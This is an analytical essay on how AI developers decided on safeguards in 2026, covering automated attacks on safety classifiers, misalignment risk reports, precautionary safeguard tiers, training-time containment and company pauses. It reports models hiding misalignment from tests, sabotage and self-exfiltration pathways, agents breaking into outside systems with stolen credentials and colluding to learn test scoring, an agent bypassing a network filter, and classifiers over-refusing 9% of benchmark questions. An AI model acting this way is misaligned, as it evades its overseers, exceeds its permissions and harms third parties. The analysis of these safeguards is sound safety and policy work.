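Anthropic's own automated attacker also did better than people. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a comparison with bug bounties that covered 24 combinations of eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

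The 24 results are not independent, because they involve the same attacker and the same eight questions, and successive classifiers may share weaknesses. Even so, they are strong evidence that the bounties had missed a lot. A developer that had relied on the bounties alone would have overestimated its safeguards.

Anthropic can now attack every new classifier in two days instead of waiting months, but outsiders might build similar attack systems. Anthropic's roadmap commits the company to the effort of keeping its protections rigorous, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

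### When the model may recognise the test

Unlike a filter, an AI model might deliberately behave better because it is being tested. This makes safeguards against misalignment the hardest to assess, because the evidence that they work comes partly from the behaviour of the model they are meant to contain.

Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 95% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If they catch only 20%, because misaligned models can often recognise a test, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%. To interpret a clean result, the developer has to know how well the model can hide misalignment.

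Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report accordingly begins with a claim about hiding. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the argument. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself to outside computers. It then splits misalignment into a *known* kind, which it has reason to think exists, and two unknown kinds. *Pervasive* misalignment affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

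chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims.

| Claim | Main support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | In tests, they are poor at hiding their reasoning and actions | Anthropic says many of the other claims fail if this one is false |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The known cases came from models trying to finish a task | Deliberately poor work is hard to detect |
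| 3. Severe, pervasive, unknown misalignment is very unlikely | Anthropic saw none in earlier models that it trained in similar ways | Anthropic is less confident since the Hugging Face breach |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, context-dependent, unknown misalignment is low | Similar evidence, and models are not yet able to complete every step of a catastrophe | Rare behaviour is easier to miss |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would have to try repeatedly, and monitors would notice | Some harm needs only one success |
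| 6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent such harm from pervasive, unknown misalignment | Mainly that this kind is unlikely to exist | Anthropic itself is not confident |
| 7. The eight pathways cover enough of the danger | Anthropic could think of no others that mattered as much | There may be pathways that nobody has thought of |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose is low | It would be hard to do undetected, and few people would want to | Motives are hard to know |

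Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. When it published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards off, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

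thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the overall rating and thinks the first claim is probably true for now. His objection is to the evidence, which comes from evaluations. A model with strong covert abilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. He also rejects the sixth claim, since pervasive misalignment that stays unknown has by definition escaped detection, and a company is unlikely to prevent harm from something it hasn't detected. On the seventh, he argues that dealing with eight dangers says little about a ninth if the company prepared specifically for those eight.

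The fifth claim, like the inference from the 300 failed attacks, assumes that the attempts are independent. If monitors have a 30% chance of noticing each attempt, they have a 97% chance of noticing at least one of ten independent attempts. But a misaligned model might act only where it expects no monitoring, and then all ten attempts could go unnoticed.

thezvi doubts the monitoring for a more practical reason. In one evaluation, Claude models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real systems in three incidents, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, so the episode is not a direct test of how well it monitors its own systems. It does weaken the general argument that somebody would have noticed.

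Outside review helps with only some of these problems. METR (2025) examined an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its one disagreement was that the model could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, but that reason gets weaker with each new model. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues also relies on models having limited capabilities. It assumes that models behave in deployment as they did in testing, partly because the models of 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably.

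Developers can test whether their detectors catch a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Anthropic has done this and found the bad behaviour easy to see. The LessWrong post calls this a weak argument, and on its own it is, because a detector that catches an obvious flaw may still miss a subtle one. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used such models to test its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended.

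Anthropic had also checked a sample of its training data for anything that conflicted with the principles it wants Claude to follow. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later rerun again flagged nothing. The data may well be clean, but Anthropic would have to plant a problem in it to find out whether the check could have caught one.

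## Activating stronger safeguards as a precaution

Developers often cannot tell from tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the model may be due for release before better tests are ready. In *precautionary activation*, the developer has not established that the model crossed the threshold, but applies the higher tier of safeguards because it cannot rule that out.

Activating stronger safeguards as a precaution changes what the developer has to prove. Suppose a company accepts a conclusion only when it is 95% confident, and thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has crossed the threshold. The model doesn't need stronger safeguards if they are required only after the company has shown that a model is dangerous, but it does need them if they are required until the company has shown that the model is safe. The two rules give different answers for every model whose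 chance of having crossed the threshold is between 5% and 95%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used the second rule. To keep a model under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic had to argue convincingly that it had not overlooked a serious threat. Its tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out those skills, with the model's safety training removed. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of tests.

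If Anthropic could not make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It would then have to make a similar case about the next threshold up, to show that the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic expected there might be a "substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.3-Codex

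Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Its previous top model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, but it had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next top model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before they became necessary, and it wanted to start finding their faults.

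Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it was different in kind from any model they had tested before. None of this established that a novice could make a weapon with its help, and Anthropic said it might lower the model to ASL-2 if further tests showed that ASL-2 safeguards were enough. At the same time, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 because its improvements were more modest and did not bring it near the threshold.

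OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code on a virtual computer. OpenAI had already warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, always-on automated monitors, and action against users who broke the rules.

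Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a weaker example. In August 2025 the company reported that the model's knowledge of some stages of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was enough to reach an alert threshold. The alert means only that a critical level may be near, so the company was not treating the model as though it had reached one.

In February 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to hacking. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Again the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. It used an older, less capable model to handle requests that looked risky, and set up a programme to give vetted security professionals freer access.

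### When precaution is worth its cost

A developer in this position can weigh the cost of the safeguards against the harm they might prevent. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the loss from being under-protected if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards, which the developer pays whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Activation is worthwhile when

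p × L > C

In a hypothetical case where the loss would be 1,000, safeguards that cost 10 are worth activating once the probability of that loss exceeds 1%, and safeguards that cost 300 are worth activating once it exceeds 30%.

| Cost of the safeguards | Lowest probability that justifies them | The same, if the company counts only a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 300 | 30% | No probability is high enough |

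A company that activates stronger safeguards when a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous will usually be protecting people from a danger that doesn't exist. But if it does this for 100 such models, it spends 1,000 in total and prevents one loss of 1,000 on average, so it breaks even.

The last column applies to a company that ignores most of the harm to outsiders. Such a company may still take cheap precautions, partly to protect its reputation, but it would not pay for the expensive safeguards even if it were certain that its model had crossed the threshold.

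L includes only harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would stop 90% of a possible loss of 1,000, L is 900 and the two break-even probabilities rise to about 1.1% and 33%. L also depends on how many people try to misuse the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so at least some people try.

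The developer can sometimes do better by paying for another test before deciding whether to activate the safeguards. Suppose p is 20% and a test that costs 5 would settle the question. The table compares the expected totals, including the cost of safeguards and any loss.

| Choice | Safeguards cost 10 | Safeguards cost 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Activate now | 10 | 300 |
| Do not activate | 200 | 200 |
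| Test, then activate only if necessary | 7 | 65 |

The test saves 135 when the safeguards are expensive but only 3 when they are cheap, so a developer with cheap safeguards has little reason to find out whether a model needs them. In practice, a test may take months and still be inconclusive, and the developer then has to choose between the options in the first two rows.

Critics could use these numbers to argue that precaution is easy only while the next tier of safeguards adds little burden. All the activations so far fit this claim. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 classifiers to need only moderate extra computing and to affect a narrow range of conversations, and it had started preparing the safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them.

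However, the loss may grow along with the cost. If the loss from being under-protected at the next threshold would be 30,000, then safeguards that cost 300 are again worth activating at a 1% probability. A developer that becomes less cautious at a higher threshold therefore has to show that the cost of safeguards has risen faster than the potential loss.

### Anthropic's 2026 decisions on weapons

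In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its models had crossed either of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: *CB-1*, for known weapons, and *CB-2*, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Its CB-1 safeguards were already running, but the recommended security for CB-2 is near RAND's SL4, which the company does not appear to have reached. This difference makes the two decisions a good test of the claim about affordability.

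Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model released as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains the June decisions. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed the CB-1 threshold, and it treated the model as though it had. On a test of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.91 and 0.77 on two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Anthropic added that it would have classified the model as CB-1 by default without compelling evidence against doing so.

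For CB-2, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold but was close to it. Its strongest evidence that the model might have crossed came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models, and each team worked on protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

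This suggests that Mythos 5 can make up for missing expertise, but six teams is a small sample. If the ranking were random, two or more non-specialist teams would have beaten all the specialists one time in five. The exercise also relied on the graders' estimate of how long the work would take without AI.

The main evidence against CB-2 was that the model rarely produced new ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. It carried out plans in which it had already identified mistakes, and its assessments were too optimistic until experts challenged them. In a separate trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, so it could be overestimating or underestimating the model's capabilities.

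Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusions in September. In a repeat of the rice exercise, the teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Anthropic gave two more reasons for deciding against CB-2. The model sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, and its laboratory plans ignored limits such as available space and staff.

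*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis posted on LessWrong, partly supports the September decision. It agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2 but objects to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Perhaps fewer than ten experts provided the most important evidence, and only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic let outsiders assess some other risks before the release but has not disclosed any such assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

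The post also says that one automated test may have understated the model's ability. The test involved designing RNA sequences, and the post estimates that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, measured in money. This gap matters less than the shortage of experts, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the best people on the test. Anthropic decided against CB-2 because of weaknesses in the model's judgment, which the test does not measure well.

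Anthropic seems to have used a different standard of proof for each threshold. It assumed that the model had crossed CB-1 unless it found compelling evidence otherwise. For CB-2, it weighed mixed evidence and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the higher threshold, which is hard for a model close to that threshold.

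The threshold has also changed. In version 2.2, the upper threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program, for example by greatly speeding up its existing work. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success, so it would have had trouble ruling out that the model met the old threshold. CB-2 instead covers models that can replace a world-leading specialist, which is a different and probably stricter condition.

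Anthropic last revised the threshold for new weapons, to "better track the threat model of concern", on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the June decision. The timing looks convenient, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company may have found a fault in the old wording while testing the model.

Anthropic also took precautions without applying the CB-2 label. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and said it would offer the full abilities of Mythos 5 only to vetted users. It did not add security that could reliably stop a state. Anthropic wrote that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a "significant chance" of getting the unprotected model's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were currently prioritising this.

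The decision rule can explain this mixture if Anthropic applied it to each safeguard separately. A classifier costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, so even a modest chance that the model has crossed CB-2 justifies using one. SL4 security costs far more and takes longer to build, so justifying it requires a higher probability. Deciding on each safeguard separately is better than an all-or-nothing decision because a developer that cannot afford the full tier can still adopt the part it can afford.

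The claim about affordability therefore describes Anthropic's behaviour fairly well, since the company was more cautious about the safeguards it could add quickly than about the expensive ones. Whether that was reasonable depends on p, L and C, and Anthropic has published none of them. The missing security might be defensible if Anthropic put the chance of having crossed CB-2 at 5%, but it would be much harder to defend at 40%.

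SL4 security is only Anthropic's recommendation for the industry, so declaring that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 would not have forced the company to pay for it. This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic avoided the CB-2 label to save money. But the declaration would have shown that Anthropic was selling a model without the security it recommends.

### Objections to acting on doubt

A company that has already activated the safeguards has less reason to keep studying the threshold. In both system cards, Anthropic says that when the necessary safeguards are in place, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible for the company, because a test has little value when the safeguards are only a small burden, but other people need the information too. A government planning its defences would want to know whether current models help one novice in a thousand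 or one in ten, and a company's statement that it could not rule out a model having crossed the threshold is compatible with both.

More than fifteen months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it hard to say with full confidence whether its best model passed the threshold for known weapons. Precaution is probably not the main reason for this uncertainty, since Anthropic kept testing and the tests were ambiguous. Anthropic now plans to drop one of the tests, on designing DNA, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. In cybersecurity, where researchers can check a result by running the attack, OpenAI resolved its doubts about GPT-6 Astra in less than a month.

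A developer can limit this problem by promising to finish the investigation after it activates the safeguards and setting a date for publishing the result. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but its announcement gave no deadline.

Precaution also leads to refusals that protect nobody if the model is below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that it put coverage ahead of precision in Fable 5's classifiers to release the model sooner. Independent testers then gave the model Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused 9% of the questions, though few of those it refused can have been attempts to build a weapon.

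When safeguards block a question to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user which model answered. The user gets a slightly worse answer rather than none, so precaution does less harm. Programmers who build on Fable 5 get a refusal by default and have to turn on this fallback themselves. Fallbacks also make the model harder to evaluate. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

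Some needless refusals do the developer little harm. Fable 5 has another classifier for requests about building frontier AI models, because Anthropic worries about helping less careful developers, though it says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. The company already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, so this precaution also serves its commercial interests. Companies are likely to act most quickly on uncertain risks like this one, where the precaution also benefits them.

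A label also becomes less informative if companies apply it to every model they are unsure about. In 2025, ASL-3 distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. By June 2026, Anthropic described its ASL-3 classifiers as part of the standard safeguards on all its recent frontier models. The CB-1 label now carries over from one model to the next. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another LessWrong post, reasons that Mythos 5.1 is presumably at least as capable as Mythos 5 and so must be treated as CB-1. That is a safe assumption for choosing safeguards, but it adds no new evidence about the weapons threshold.

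Even Anthropic has described the label inconsistently. The summary of the September system card says the company judges that Mythos 5.1 *has* CB-1 capabilities. The main text says only that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them and that it is hard to be sure. A journalist who read only the summary could reasonably report that Anthropic had found these capabilities in the model, though it had not.

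Models with the same label can also have different safeguards. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has CB-1 safeguards but not the extra biology classifiers, because Anthropic considers it weaker than the Mythos models. Yet according to the September card, Opus 5 was the previous best model on the RNA design test. Anthropic may be right that Opus 5 is weaker overall, but readers can't tell from the "CB-1" label which of these models has the stronger protection.

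Companies could fix most of this by reporting the finding and the safeguards separately. In a system card, Anthropic might put the chance that Mythos 5.1 has crossed CB-1 at 70% and CB-2 at 15% (invented figures), then list the safeguards that are running. The percentages would be rough, but readers could see whether they rose from one model to the next and whether the company required a higher probability before paying for more expensive safeguards.

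## When safeguards must be in place

Anthropic and OpenAI timed most of their precautionary safeguards for a model's release, but by then a model has often existed for months. Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A rule that applied only at general release would have required no safeguards during those four months, although some of the dangers begin long before release.

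| Stage | Threats that begin here | Safeguards that have to work by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Theft of the methods for building the model; bad or planted training data | Secure computing clusters, checks on data |
| During training | Theft of the weights; a model that breaks out of its training or test environment | Security for weights, sandboxes, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Sabotage by the model; misuse by employees; AI research that outruns oversight | Limits on access, code review, monitoring of internal use |
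| Release | Misuse by customers | Filters, account checks, quick repair of jailbreaks |

Thieves can still take the weights after release, so a developer has to add safeguards at each stage without dropping the earlier ones. The stages also overlap. During reinforcement learning, a later part of training in which a model practises tasks, the model may already run code or use a network. Contractors may chat with a model before customers do, so it mattered that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors.

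Internal deployment may be the most important deadline for safeguards against misalignment. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment was more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside use. Employees, unlike customers, can let a model work on the code that trains its successors.

### What three companies require

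At the High level, OpenAI allows safeguards against misuse to wait until release but requires security controls earlier. It must protect Critical models during development, even if it never plans to release them. This requirement also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

OpenAI requires staff to run the standard capability tests before deploying a model. They choose an earlier checkpoint only if forecasts and threat models point to a possible severe risk during development. OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale" internal deployment of a model that is High in cybersecurity, but it doesn't define "large-scale". A research team could therefore use such a model for some time before anyone had to show that the safeguards worked.

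Google DeepMind has a similar rule for a different ability, speeding up AI research. In September 2025 it extended its safety-case requirement from public launches to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its capability levels for AI research, because these models can be dangerous even if they are never released.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company had to pause training of any other model that looked at least as capable. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now reviews models before internal deployment and monitors them during training, evaluations and use by employees. It describes these practices in its Risk Report and has promised to report any departure from them, which is a weaker commitment than a rule against going ahead.

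### Finding out too late

A developer that has to protect a dangerous model during training can't test the model until it is at least partly trained. The developer can forecast the model's abilities, test unfinished versions (called checkpoints), or start the safeguards early enough to allow for mistakes.

Forecasts usually start from *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures over time and called loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, engineers accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

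Loss is much easier to predict than a particular ability. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that some abilities were still hard to predict, and described a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Kaplan also notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore predict the loss correctly and still be surprised by how well the finished model hacks.

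Checkpoint tests measure abilities directly, but the results may come too late. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that a training run lasts 100 days and the model crosses a threshold on day 60. The developer tests it every 20 days and needs 10 days to run and interpret each round. In the worst case, the model crosses the threshold just after a test and the developer finds out 30 days later. To have safeguards running by day 60, the developer needs a warning sign that appears earlier by

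time between tests + time to get results + time to install the safeguard

| Invented safeguard | Time to install | Warning needed | Latest point for the warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the model off from the internet | 1 day | 31 days | Day 29 of training |
| Move training to a more secure cluster | 60 days | 90 days | 30 days before training |

Checkpoint tests are therefore good enough for quick safeguards, but slow safeguards have to be ready before the run starts. A safety margin can provide the warning if it covers 90 days of progress. If progress doubles in speed, 90 days bring twice as much improvement, so the margin has to grow.

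The developer could instead pause the run when a test result arrives and install the safeguards then. This limits how far the model can improve without safeguards, but the model may already have been over the threshold for up to 30 days, and its weights still exist during the pause. Pausing also leaves expensive chips idle unless the developer has other work for them.

Testing can itself be dangerous. To find out how well a model hacks, testers have to give it tools and something to attack. They therefore need good containment in place before the test, when they don't yet know whether the model needs it.

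### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible.

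After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI's rules for release could not have prevented this, since no customer was involved. Its rule on large-scale internal deployment might not have applied either, because the framework is unclear about whether 1,200 agents taking a test count as a deployment. The duty to protect a model during development applies at the Critical level, but OpenAI uses tests like this one to find out whether a model is Critical. A better rule would require containment for any serious test of hacking ability, whatever result the company expects.

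KTVU lists similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Meta blamed a misconfigured test environment that let its model reach the internet. An earlier deadline alone would not have prevented that, because the company presumably thought the safeguard was already in place. Somebody also has to check that the model is isolated before each test.

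Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July.

### Astra and the Critical rule

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's duty to protect Critical models during development. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and two days later began releasing it to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

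The rule worked in one important respect, since OpenAI restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. But Astra had its abilities before anyone announced them, and the restrictions came late in development, after OpenAI had trained a system capable enough to raise the question.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the order its framework sets out. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite only two weeks before it classified Astra as Critical. The pauses show that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but to know whether it kept its promise to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards, outsiders would need to see when it settled on a Critical standard and what work on Astra continued before then.

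In September OpenAI again paused work, this time on training and evaluating its most capable models, to focus on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "real competitive cost". Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. By the end of the month, OpenAI had also halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

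In November OpenAI proposed an earlier check that would require staff to make a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. The Critical rule applies only once OpenAI has found or forecast a dangerous ability, whereas a safety case would require the company to argue that continuing is safe even if nobody has found anything alarming. This suits training better, where the worst surprises come before the tests are finished. But part of the argument has to be about a model that doesn't exist yet, so it will depend heavily on forecasts and on containment that works even if the forecasts are wrong.

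At the end of November, OpenAI also suggested what developers should have to show before they pass the first of its proposed industry-wide thresholds. NDTV Profit reports that the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei described measures at several stages in his second essay on pacing AI.

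| Measure | Stated reason | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment | Smaller-scale research and development |
| Limit the use of one frontier model inside the company | More time to test it and to strengthen monitoring and controls | Limited internal use |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not yet good enough for more capable models | Sales of models already released |
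| Wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Time to study the model; a brake on self-improvement | Work on security, alignment and safety, once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use |

Some coverage conflated the first three measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but they apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain. Amodei gave no fixed length for the release pause, which will last until the classifiers improve.

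Amodei's general reason for all of this is that AI is now progressing too fast for developers to steer safely without slowing down. But he thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

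Delaying pretraining makes sense for the work involved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is improving its pretraining data. A secure cluster protects the weights from the start only if it is ready before training, and better data can't help a model already trained on the old data. Before using major new training methods, Anthropic is also checking whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

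Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress to the delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says continuing smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The release pause also has limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The latest came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

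### What a 14-day wait does

Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days sets the company back by w × (1 − 1/s) days of progress at the new speed. The table compares Anthropic's 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to require.

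| Invented effect of the new model on research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

The wait usefully slows a company most when the new model is a big improvement. A 14-day wait hardly slows research, though, and its main benefit is the time it gives people to study the model. Anthropic's automated attacker takes only a day or two to test a new set of filters, so 14 days is ample for such tests, but it is too short for a laboratory trial with novices.

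Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the wait. Safety work is hard to separate from other research. For example, if researchers use a new model to build a better detector of mistakes in code, they could use the detector to catch sabotage or to train the next model to write better code.

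### Why deadlines should come earlier

The most direct evidence for early safeguard deadlines comes from the incidents of 2026, when models broke into real companies during tests without help from customers. Rules that take effect only at release would not have covered these incidents, and they don't address the theft of an unreleased model.

Stopping before training also costs less than stopping after it, because a company that postpones a training run can use the chips for something else. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it, so a company can resist the pressure to release a trained model, but a rule should not depend on every company doing so.

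Early deadlines can also make safety work cheaper. A team that knows the containment requirements a year ahead can build the cluster and the training environments to meet them, instead of interrupting a training run to rebuild both.

### Why companies may not keep them

The practical objection is that a developer has to prepare for a model it has never seen. If its forecasts flag ten planned training runs as possibly dangerous and only two produce dangerous models, it will have delayed the other eight unnecessarily. This objection is weak for basic security and containment, which every frontier model needs anyway, but stronger for specialised safeguards such as filters for advanced biology, which developers can improve much more easily once they have the model to test them on.

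Early deadlines also penalise companies that meet them if their competitors do not. Mathur reports that Amodei estimates the leading US companies are only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

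The threat from China is a weaker argument against a delay of a few weeks than the pressure from other American companies, because America's lead over China is much longer than that. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to manage the risk of China catching up.

A delay might at least persuade others to follow, as Amodei hopes. A commenter in the forum discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* thinks a pause by one company would have a better chance later, when researchers at more companies are worried about alignment. The commenter also thinks holding back Mythos worked because Anthropic had specific concerns that people could easily understand, and doubts that a pause over vague concerns would work as well. By that standard, the release pause is easier to defend than the pretraining delay, because Anthropic can test whether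 its filters are good enough, whereas a "higher standard of safety" could mean almost anything.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice, because Anthropic's new products still arrived on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Other companies have less excuse for refusing to do the same if the sacrifice was small. If it was large, few will keep making it voluntarily, which supports Amodei's call for a law that binds everyone.

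Early deadlines are also harder to check. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see training begin. The best evidence of the delay is the company's share prospectus. Tech Trenches notes that by 26 October Anthropic had told investors it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

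## Who decides that safeguards are adequate

In January, Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security is good enough to begin the training run it postponed. Developers make most decisions about safeguards this way, though outsiders now take part in some of them. How much an outsider matters depends on four powers:

- To *advise* is to give the company an opinion that it may ignore.
- To *publish* is to tell the public what one has concluded.
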